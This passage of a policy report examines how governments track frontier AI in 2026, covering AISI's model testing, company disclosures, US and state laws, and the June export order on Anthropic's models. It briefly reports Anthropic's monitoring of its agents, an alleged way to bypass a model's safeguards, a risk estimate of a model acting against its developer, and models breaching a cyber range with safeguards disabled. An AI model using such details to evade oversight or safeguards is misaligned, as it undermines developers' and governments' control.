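Smaller institutes can draw on some of that experience. Several already use Inspect, and in June 2026 AISI released more of the software behind its tests. AISI also agreed in May to share research findings with its Australian counterpart and issued a joint statement with Germany in June.

With these tools and an ordinary account, a ministry could repeat the kind of test that AISI ran on public models in April 2024. It could test open-weight models more thoroughly, because no developer can stop it from removing the safeguards and measuring the model's underlying capabilities. Those tests would show roughly how good the best closed models were at cyber tasks four to seven months earlier. That is recent enough for many decisions, such as whether a tax office should use AI to answer letters, but too late for a government that wants to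 fix its hospitals' software before attackers have the same model.

### Access by consent

Voluntary access lasts only as long as the developer agrees to it and the developer's government does not object. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that it lost early access for 17 days in autumn 2026 after the White House intervened. Even when relations are good, a tester who depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to avoid publishing anything that would embarrass it, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the tester has withheld findings.

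In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough, in a letter published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) went further in November, listing the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in Britain's approach. It also identified gaps in the independent checking of companies' safety claims and in controls on how they train models and use them internally.

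The government has not committed to any particular intervention. Narayan (2026) told the business committee's chair that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". AISI says it prefers to help the industry agree on good practice that could later become formal standards, and does not want to impose requirements on developers.

AISI's caution is easier to understand from a tester's point of view. Companies share unreleased models with AISI partly because it helps them find faults and cannot punish them for what it finds. If a law turned the testers into inspectors, a company might provide the model but not the help of engineers who can explain an odd result or supply a version without safeguards. Britain could reduce this problem by giving the legal power to a separate regulator and leaving AISI to test. But a British law would still mainly affect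 companies that want to sell in Britain, and it could not overrule an American order to withhold a model.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making AISI less dependent on early access. They want it to help British testing firms grow and to do more research, such as on how to identify and trace the actions of AI agents. This would keep AISI useful and its staff in practice if a company stopped cooperating. But ministers would still lose their early view of new models, which is the main reason to have government testers.

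Burnham's proposal would bring testers closer to the companies. One of his four principles is that independent experts should check whether developers manage risks effectively, and he suggested that these experts could be "embedded within the AI labs". Testers inside a laboratory could see how it uses its models long before release, which tests run from London cannot show. They would need the company's consent or a law that the United States accepted, and strict rules on what they could tell their own government. Many would have to live in or near San Francisco, which would give Britain a better reason for an office there than it had in 2024.

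## The case for following AI from home

Testers can enter an AI laboratory only with the company's agreement, which most ministries don't have. They depend instead on what they can read, what people tell them and what other governments share. Officials can collect much of this information without living in California. On this view, a government should spend its money on analysts at home and otherwise use the embassies, agreements and travel budgets it already has.

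A permanent post is worth its cost only if it produces reports that the ministry could not have put together without it, and there may not be many of those. Ittelson and Rauchbauer found that by 2023 the move to online meetings had already made location matter less and the choice of channel matter more.

### Analysts and public sources

An analyst at home can start with the reports that developers publish alongside their major models, which describe the tests they ran and the weaknesses they found. Benchmark indexes then let the analyst compare models from different companies. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score and publishes an uncertainty range for it. The leading score rose from about 153 in November 2025, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, to nearly 159 in March 2026, for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. GPT-5.3 Codex scored about one point more than GPT-5.2 Pro, but their uncertainty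 ranges overlap so much that an analyst should not tell a minister that either is better.

Other public sources help with longer-term questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a free yearly survey, counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea. It also covers computing power, data centres, patents and the movement of skilled people. The report would be useful to a ministry planning a ten-year research budget, but of little help in the week a new model comes out.

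Company finances have become easier to follow. In August 2026, *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue at over $40 billion, three times the figure of a year earlier. Anthropic's had grown from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first three months of 2026. While both companies were private, outsiders had to piece such figures together. Since Anthropic's shares began trading in November, American securities law has required it to publish quarterly accounts and describe the main risks to its business. Investors can sue over a misleading filing, so a company has to be more careful there than in a blog post. Filings contain a lot about money and customers but very little about what the next model will be able to do.

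Two or three analysts, some subscriptions and accounts with the leading models would cost much less than an office abroad. In a middle-income country, the $100,000 or more that Britain expected to pay each technical employee in San Francisco might pay for the whole team. The analysts can also try a new model on their own country's tax forms or in its languages, which a diplomat in Palo Alto has little time to do.

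### Facts that companies used to keep to themselves

The case for following AI from home grew stronger in autumn 2026, when two companies published facts they had kept internal. Anthropic had already released some previously unreported internal data earlier that year in *When AI builds itself*. In September it went further with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

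Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic estimated its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its internal documents and messages for July and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had taken it over. The rating scale ran from no AI to full autonomy, which none of the work had reached by August. In February, Claude had led less than 1% of the work.

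Outsiders should be wary of an AI model's ratings of work by models in its own family. But if Anthropic used the same method for both months, any bias probably affected both figures, so the steep rise is more reliable than the 26% itself.

Anthropic also reported that its live monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions its agents made in August, or over 20,000 decisions. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and around 50 of these reached a human reviewer. A diplomat would have been unlikely to get any of these figures from an informal conversation.

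IT之家 published a summary in Chinese at about 4:20 p.m. San Francisco time, less than an hour after Campbell's article appeared. An official in Beijing could have read the details before a consulate in California had written its cable.

In November, OpenAI published a record of its pretraining loss. A language model first learns by predicting text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so a lower figure is better. The record covers 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Researchers at METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, looked for changes in the trend. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), they calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than before.

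This information is valuable to competitors. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who admitted this but thought the industry's need for shared safety measures was more urgent. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo remarked that OpenAI had shared more than Anthropic. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer published his company's curve and described it as a response in kind. Companies rarely share such data, according to Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but one company's disclosure evidently puts some pressure on others to disclose.

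Anyone using these figures needs to know what they leave out. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results on practice tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A ministry that followed only the loss would have missed that improvement. Kaplan and Lorica both published their warnings, so an analyst at home could have read them as soon as anyone in California.

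A careful reader might even have expected the acceleration. In the forum post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that it mostly fits what people in the field already knew. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had publicly described a model from around March as two years of research coming together. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to be certain. Such a pattern is also much easier to see once the figures are out.

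### Disclosure required by law

A company can stop publishing voluntary figures at any time. Disclosures required by law are more reliable, and they cost a foreign ministry almost nothing because another government collects them. But each law specifies who receives the confidential reports, and the list does not usually include foreign ministries.

The EU's AI Act imposes the most detailed duties. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the material they used for training. They must also keep technical documents, including the amount of computing power used in training, and give them to the EU AI Office or a national regulator on request. Developers of the most powerful models must also notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

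Anyone can read the training summary, but the AI Office and national regulators must protect confidential information. Even inside the EU, a foreign ministry is not normally the regulator, so Danish diplomats would have to ask another Danish authority, which might be unable to answer. The AI Act does allow the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only under an agreement that protects it. If the Swiss or Kenyan government wants the AI Office's information, it would do better to negotiate such an agreement than to open a consulate in San Francisco.

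California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, similarly combines public and confidential reporting. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries may be the most valuable documents the law requires, because government testers usually know least about internal use.

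The Office of Emergency Services can pass incident reports to the governor, the state legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. Foreign governments are not on the list, and California's public records law does not apply to the reports. A consul general in San Francisco therefore has no more right to see them than an official in Lisbon. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary of incidents that does not identify the companies. A diplomat with good contacts in Sacramento might get a general impression of the incidents sooner, which is a small argument for posting one there.

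From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies and issue annual reports. That deadline will help officials in New York, but foreign ministries will still have to wait until the state or the company makes something public.

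These laws should give analysts at home a regular supply of comparable documents. But they will do little to help a ministry learn of an incident in the week it happens, unless its government has an agreement with the authority that receives the report.

### Company envoys

Some companies now send their own representatives to governments. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar would be its first chief global affairs officer, leading its policy work and its relations with governments worldwide. Cuéllar had been president of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institution, and before that a justice of California's Supreme Court. He reports to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*).

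His job is nearly the reverse of a tech ambassador's. A ministry that deals with him or his staff doesn't have to work out the company's structure from outside, which Bay Area diplomats found so difficult. Someone who answers to the president can also probably get a reply from the engineers faster than a local policy manager can. The ministry doesn't need to be nearby either. Microsoft's digital diplomacy staff work with governments from Washington, New York, Brussels and Geneva, and in Ittelson and Rauchbauer's interviews, diplomats outside the Bay Area mentioned Microsoft more than any other company.

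The ministry pays only for its officials' time, and it may learn facts the company holds, such as a release date or the reason for a delay. But the envoy works for the company and will present those facts to its advantage. Anthropic also described Cuéllar's role as dealing with heads of state and policy leaders. Britain or Japan can expect a visit, but a small country with few paying customers may wait a long time for a meeting.

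A company's envoy is least reliable on what the American government will permit. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a Pentagon blacklist and disputes over export controls badly strained the company's relations with Washington. Cuéllar could tell a foreign minister what Anthropic hoped would happen, but the minister would also need to hear from the officials who would decide.

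### Washington and agreements between governments

Nearly every government that might open a post in San Francisco already has an embassy in Washington, whose existing staff can follow AI policy at little extra cost. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, the officials who could explain or change the order worked in Washington. Companies also deal directly with embassies. An embassy's main advantage is in state-restricted information. American officials will not hand that information over, but they may explain who can have access to it and on what terms.

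Formal agreements can make such conversations routine. In November 2026 the United States and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, a pact to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. The others were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain, with Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden expected to follow, according to Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*. The participants plan five joint working groups, including ones on supply chains, the use of AI in important industries, and AI resilience.

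Officials in those groups will meet their American counterparts regularly and may learn early which technologies Washington considers sensitive, but they will not necessarily learn what an unreleased model can do. Combs (2026) reports in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* that the declaration is meant to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. It may therefore lead to more restrictions on information as well as more sharing among its members.

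An American under secretary of state convened the retreat where officials signed the declaration, and a government needed good relations with Washington to take part. The retreat had little to do with San Francisco's outposts. Denmark, France and Switzerland, which have done as much as anyone to develop tech diplomacy in the Bay Area, were not among the first ten signatories or the three expected to join them.

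The declaration belongs to Pax Silica, an American initiative on the AI supply chain with 24 member countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* supports the initiative but notes that critics call it non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the United States. The initiative also leaves out Canada and Mexico. China has a different objection. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) condemns the signatories as an "exclusive small circle". Governments outside the group cannot use this channel, and those inside depend on American goodwill, as Britain's testers found when they lost early access to models in the autumn despite a formal partnership.

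### Visits, unofficial delegations and shared posts

Much of the information is shared only in conversation, but a government without a post can still send people to hear it. A week in San Francisco probably costs less than $10,000 per official, so two officials could go four times a year for less than the pay of one technical employee living there. They would arrive with questions from their ministry and could report the answers to the people who would use them as soon as they got home.

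The visitors do not have to be officials. In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters to brief technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety. The group also held meetings in New York and Washington and attended an invitation-only conference in Berkeley, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026). Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions that Concordia hosted.

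The delegation came to explain Chinese work, but it also learned from the questions people asked. Kwan Yee Ng, who runs Concordia's international work, said American researchers especially wanted to know whether China would consider slowing its AI development if the United States did the same. They also asked how seriously Chinese companies took the risks. A month later, when Donald Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Chinese officials would have had good reason to want to know that OpenAI's staff were asking these questions.

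It is not publicly known whether Concordia told the Chinese government what it had heard. OpenAI's engineers would probably have been more cautious with staff from the Chinese consulate, so the group's independence was part of its value. But a ministry cannot direct an independent delegation or count on a report from it. A government can fund researchers to attend the same conferences and invite them to talk about the trip, as long as everyone is open about the arrangement.

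Visits work best for questions that can wait. The companies know when the visitors are coming and can prepare, and the visitors leave after a week. Someone also has to arrange the meetings. The EU's staff in San Francisco could do this for the president of the European Parliament, but a country with no post there has to rely on its embassy, a friendly consulate or emails to people who may not answer.

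Several countries could avoid this problem by sharing a post. If an adviser, an office and travel cost $300,000 a year, five governments would pay $60,000 each. The adviser would send all five the same report and spend some time on each one's questions. The EU office already does something similar for its member states.

The partners would have to agree on what to ask. They would also have to keep investment promotion out of the adviser's job, because countries competing for an AI company's next office will not want to share what they know about its plans. The shared adviser would hear much of the same circulating information as a national one but could not speak for any single minister, so the companies might take the post less seriously.

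### Chosen by the companies, and late

Nearly all the cheaper channels depend on what others choose to release. AI companies have been the main source of information about frontier AI and its risks (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), and the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves.

METR's work on Anthropic is the best evidence for this objection. Its researchers spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed AI was much of the reason. The terms of access let Anthropic remove non-public information from the published version, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company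 removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

Public information can also arrive late. OpenAI's loss began falling faster around February 2026, but the public didn't see the figures until November. A government writing its cybersecurity plans that summer would have relied on an outdated trend for some of the most important evidence.

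There is a fairly strong reply to the objection that companies select what they publish. A company that invites evaluators in but withholds evidence from the readers of their report will not give that evidence to a foreign consul. A ministry at home can at least compare OpenAI's figures with Anthropic's, and both with outside tests, financial filings and the experience of its own country's companies. Such comparisons are better at exposing exaggerated claims than at revealing something every company prefers to hide. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations ongoing access to its internal systems, which would make its published figures easier to trust.

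The reply is weaker on delay. If gw is right, people in the field knew that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled and then recovered. A diplomat who spoke to them every week might have heard about it months before November. Brockman's public remark gave analysts elsewhere a clue, but they would have had to pick it out from hundreds of similar claims by company executives. No outpost is publicly known to have spotted the change either, though a cable on the subject would have stayed confidential.

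Both of the autumn's disclosures also came from companies whose leaders wanted the industry to coordinate its pace. Pachocki and Kaplan published their figures to support that effort. If that effort fails, or a new chief executive thinks the figures help rivals too much, analysts at home could lose their best material without warning. They would still have the documents the law requires, which contain much less about what happens inside the companies.

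A delay of several months matters more for some decisions than for others. An education ministry choosing software for schools can usually accept it, but a government protecting hospitals from new hacking tools may not be able to. That government has a better reason to pay for someone in San Francisco. It still needs analysts at home, because a cable about an unexpected fall in pretraining loss is of little use if nobody in the capital can tell whether the fall matters.

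## What the host country and the companies allow

A foreign government's analysts at home and its advisers in Palo Alto both depend on permission from the American government and the companies. The American government decides which foreign officials may work near the companies, and it can forbid the companies to share a model with foreigners. The companies decide who sees anything the government hasn't restricted. For years these limits mainly affected Russia and China, but in 2026 the United States applied them to its closest allies.

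### The American case against foreign posts

The main American worry is spying. An intelligence officer can hold an ordinary consular title, go to the same conferences as a tech envoy and ask the same questions. Counterintelligence officers may not be able to tell them apart until one asks for something secret. Even an honest diplomat's contact list would help a spy recruit sources, since it shows who works on what and who enjoys talking about it.

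The United States can act on this worry without proving anything in court, because a consulate exists only with its consent. At the end of August 2017 the State Department gave Russia two days to close its consulate in San Francisco. The official reason was to seek parity after Russia had just forced the United States to cut its diplomatic staff in Russia by several hundred, though American officials had long suspected the consulate's staff of spying on the region's technology industry. The next year the United States also closed the Russian consulate in Seattle, which left Russia with no consulate on the West Coast.

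The closure of China's consulate in Houston in July 2020 had more to do with technology. The State Department gave Beijing 72 hours to close it and said it wanted to protect American intellectual property and private information. China denied the accusations of spying and closed the American consulate in Chengdu in return. Most of the American projects in the Chinese science ministry's bulletin had come from Houston, although such matchmaking is mostly lawful. China kept its consulate in San Francisco, the one nearest the AI companies, so the closure probably did little to limit what Chinese officials heard about AI.

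Closing a consulate also does not stop spies who work elsewhere. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing the company's AI trade secrets, which he could access as an employee.

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets and limited government, has raised a different objection, that the EU has no need of "tech embassies" in American cities. The argument has some force, because the EU already has a delegation in Washington and the big technology companies keep plenty of staff in Brussels. Americans who think European technology rules do harm have a further reason to object, since the EU's officials in San Francisco are there partly to explain those rules, and Californian legislators may come to favour similar ones.

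Europeans can reply that this is ordinary diplomacy, and that Americans do the same in Brussels. The US mission to the EU follows European technology laws closely and argues against those it dislikes. The EU office in San Francisco cannot enforce European rules. A Californian company that has to comply with the AI Act may also prefer to ask someone in the same city about it.

This is a good response to the objection that the office is improper, but it does less to show that the office is needed. The need depends on what staff in San Francisco learn that their colleagues in Washington and Brussels would miss.

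### Where lawful reporting ends

The Vienna conventions let diplomats and consuls gather information by lawful means, so American law largely sets the limits on what they can do. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime to steal a trade secret for a foreign government's benefit, or to receive one knowing it was taken without permission. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because others do not have it, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Both business plans and computer code can qualify.

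Suppose a consul asks an engineer about a new model. If the engineer repeats something from the company's website, neither has done anything wrong. If the engineer says that the release has slipped to the spring, the engineer may be breaking a promise to the employer, and the consul would be wise not to press for details. If the engineer offers a file of unpublished training code and the consul accepts it, the consul is probably committing a crime.

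Export controls can make a conversation unlawful even if the company approves of it. American rules treat revealing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export", and explaining a method aloud can count as one. Published information is exempt, but the company may need a licence to share anything else on the control list, so an employee who refuses to answer a diplomat may be following the company lawyer's advice. Licence requirements normally vary by country, so a Danish official can often receive information that a Chinese official cannot.

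An official who breaks the host country's law may still avoid trial. Embassy diplomats have almost complete immunity from prosecution, while consular officers have it only for their official acts. The host government can expel either without giving a reason. Private consultants have no such immunity. Anyone working in the United States under a foreign government's direction may also have to notify the Attorney General, though accredited diplomats are exempt. A ministry that hires a local consultant instead of a consul to save money should therefore take legal advice before sending the consultant any questions.

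### The June order

Anthropic had restricted its strongest model before the government did. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026 but gave Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. It provided this access through Project Glasswing, a programme it ran with the US government. Most foreign ministries would therefore have had no access to Mythos 5 even without the government's restriction.

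Anthropic received the order to cut off foreign nationals at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, and the order covered even its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used its export control powers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed that the department sent the letter.

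The government banned only foreigners from using the models. Anthropic chose to switch them off for everyone, probably because it had no quick way to tell which of its users were American. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed controls to check users' nationality.

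The reason for the order is less certain than the order itself, because the main account comes from Anthropic, which objected to it. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details, but that it understood the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration that revealed a few minor software flaws, and it found that other public models could also detect them. It also thought the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

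Britain knew more about those safeguards than almost any other foreign government. AISI, other outside testers, Anthropic's own teams and the US government had together spent thousands of hours trying to break them before the launch. Britain still received no exemption, and it is not publicly known whether anyone warned AISI. Expertise and early access to a model evidently do not give a government a say in what Washington does with it.

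A resident diplomat could have gained a few hours at most. When the letter arrived, it was early afternoon in San Francisco, 10:21 p.m. in London and 11:21 p.m. in Brussels. A consul with a good contact at Anthropic might have alerted a minister that night, but Anthropic published its statement the same day. A warning before the letter would have had to come from Washington, because Anthropic seems to have been surprised too. No public source describes what the European posts in San Francisco did that Friday.

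### Who got access back, and when

Keir Starmer's government, then in its last weeks, spent the weekend lobbying the White House to restore British access, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*. One unnamed source close to President Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of this. The White House may have put it more politely to the British, but the request failed, and the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were American.

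ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost access, while the American companies Dragos and Cisco confirmed that they could still use Mythos Preview, an older version of the model. About 200 organisations, including the US government, had received the preview under Project Glasswing, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026), which follows a Bloomberg report. The preview had already found thousands of software vulnerabilities, so ENISA, which helps protect European networks, had good reason to want it.

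The order named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. A local official could have helped a little by asking Anthropic which version ENISA had been using, whether the order covered it, and whether the older preview was an option. Someone in Brussels could have emailed the same questions, though the answer might have taken longer during a busy week. ENISA gained access in September, about three months after the order. There is no public account of the EU office in San Francisco helping to arrange it.

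On 26 June, Anthropic announced that it could restore Mythos 5 to certain American organisations and was still working with the government on wider access (Euronews, *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations*, 2026). Fable 5 returned in July. The source for that month is a personal blog (paddo, *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, 2026), but the date fits Anthropic's later releases. Users complained that the restored model seemed less capable. Within a day, an outside tester found that the model was the same, but that its safeguards were passing the hardest tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

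Anthropic had described that arrangement at the launch in June, though it expected the safeguards to affect fewer than 5% of sessions. An analyst at home with an ordinary account could have read the launch notes and run the comparison. This is the only part of the dispute that a government could check by testing the product.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

On 1 September Anthropic released two versions of its next model. Fable 5.1 was for general use, while only vetted people and organisations could use Mythos 5.1 directly. AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 beforehand. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026).

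Unnamed sources told the Financial Times that the news worried people in the British government and in AISI itself, according to Ticong (2026), *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. They had reason to worry, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, rated its hacking abilities as the strongest of any model the company had released. It also raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from a model acting against its developer's intentions from "very low" to "low". Anthropic was still giving some outsiders access, since METR had tested the model.

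AISI's loss was serious but limited. Fable 5.1 is the same underlying model, and AISI could presumably test it as soon as it went on sale. But AISI could not see the model early or easily measure what it would do with fewer safeguards.

At first this looked like Anthropic's own decision, and several headlines treated it that way. The company's announcement hinted at something else. It described Mythos 5.1 as available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and promised to work with the US government on including international partners. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, sets out who confirmed what:

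- A senior American official, whom Politico did not name, explained that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared a model with partners.
- Politico traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity.
- A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.
- AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that it had no access to Anthropic's model, but his statement is evidence of the gap and not of its cause.
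- Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply.

Officials from two governments therefore agreed that the request existed, so it is fairly well established even without a document. It had much less legal force than the June order. Anthropic could have refused, although it might not have felt very free to do so after losing its newest product for weeks in the summer. It is probably fairest to say that the White House asked and Anthropic chose to go along.

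The public evidence does not show when the policy began. The American official claimed that it had applied to "every new frontier model". But OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, two days after Mythos 5.1 came out, and it includes two evaluations by AISI. Kelly reported that the Cabinet Office had also confirmed that AISI tested the model before release. Perhaps American officials had finished with GPT-6 Astra early enough for AISI to test it before release, or perhaps the White House made its request only after OpenAI had shared the model. Anthropic may also have been more cautious than OpenAI because of what happened in June.

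*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted the September report as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Stan names only one model that AISI did not get, Mythos 5.1, so the request seems to explain the first refusal rather than add a second.

A consulate in San Francisco would have struggled to add much at this stage. AISI's staff deal with Anthropic's engineers, so they would have noticed the missing model before any diplomat did. A well-placed consul might have learned from someone at the company that the obstacle was in Washington. London would then have known whom to lobby and would not have blamed Anthropic. This may have happened, but nobody has reported it. Burnham, by then prime minister, had met Trump at the United Nations two days before Politico's story appeared. It is not publicly known whether they discussed the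 testing.

### The October reversal and the November models

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), Reuters repeated the story but got no immediate comment from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic. A day later Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said publicly that AISI would keep testing the most powerful models before release and that Britain had worked closely with the United States to secure this.

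The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying. Narayan partly credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives hosted by King Charles. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Neither account mentions the consulate in San Francisco. Its staff may have helped bring executives to the summit or passed on what the companies wanted, but the decision was up to the White House.

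Cavanaugh and Camilleri counted 17 days from Politico's report of the request to The Telegraph's report of the reversal, so their figure reflects when the public learned of each event. Mythos 5.1 came out without British testing on 1 September, 40 days before the reversal became public, and AISI must have missed its usual chance to test the model some time before the release.

The terms of the reversal are not public either, and American officials may still get access to models before the British do. The United States has been building up its own checks, and Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let it review their models before release. A few days' delay would hardly matter for a long-term study, but it would matter more to the British officials who have used frontier AI to look for weak spots in government systems. Two pilot projects had found more than 1,000 possible weak spots by October.

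Britain tested at least one of the leading models released in November before its launch, regaining the kind of access it had lost two months earlier. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed commentary on the system card, lists a section on AISI's testing in its contents. AISI's own December report on monitoring also describes tests on a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 without safeguards. The company's and the tester's accounts agree, and neither relies on an unnamed source.

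The evidence for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is a little weaker. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November. Two weeks later, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described how the model had performed on a "cyber range", a practice network that testers attack. GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor both found a way into this range, called Zero Energy, although its designers had reviewed its security and had not planted one.

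AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, which an ordinary customer cannot do, so OpenAI must have cooperated. The published summary does not give the dates of the tests. Some of the testing probably happened before release, because AISI would have had to work very fast to do everything in the two weeks afterwards. But the summary is also consistent with AISI getting the model on launch day.

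Anthropic has made it easier to request access to Mythos without going through a government. Organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply through its verification programmes, which it had recently expanded, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A national cybersecurity agency can presumably apply from its own capital. A consul who knows the people running the programme might speed up a slow application, but could not bypass a new American order.

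The table separates the decisions of governments from those of companies, and shows what kind of evidence there is for each.

| Date in 2026 | What changed | Who decided | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Foreign nationals lost the right to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department | Company statement, which a US official confirmed in part |
| 12 June | Everyone else lost both models too | Anthropic, to comply with the order | Company statement |
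| Mid-June | Britain failed to get an exemption | White House | Unnamed source for the refusal |
| 26 June | Certain American organisations could use Mythos 5 again | US government | Company statement |
| 1 September | AISI missed Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic, probably at the White House's request | AISI's director for the missing access, unnamed officials for the reason |
| 11–12 October | Britain regained early testing | White House, after British lobbying | Newspaper report, then a British minister on the record |
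| 9 November | Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 after AISI had tested it | Anthropic, with no known American objection | System card and AISI's own report |

### Allies, rivals and small states

Britain and the EU lost access on the day of the June order even though they were American allies. Britain had a formal testing partnership with the United States, a consulate in San Francisco and testers who had worked on the model. The EU had an office near Anthropic. Every government without such ties lost access too. The order ignored the distinctions that American export rules usually make between countries. Euronews reported talk of a "wake-up call" in Europe the next day, which was a reasonable reaction.

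Allies did better afterwards. ENISA had access again by September, and Britain, which could get the White House to listen, had regained its early testing by October. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to friendly relations and how much to usefulness. Britain's AISI finds faults that American companies and officials want to know about, so Washington has a practical reason to let it continue. A friendly government with no testers might have waited longer, but there is no clear case to compare.

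The year's events provide much less evidence about rivals. The June order treated Chinese and British citizens alike, but Anthropic did not offer its models in China, so Beijing had less official access to lose. There is also no public sign that China asked for an exemption. The closing of rivals' consulates is better evidence, because it shows that their officials can lose their post as well as their access. Those officials also cannot realistically ask the White House to share an unreleased model.

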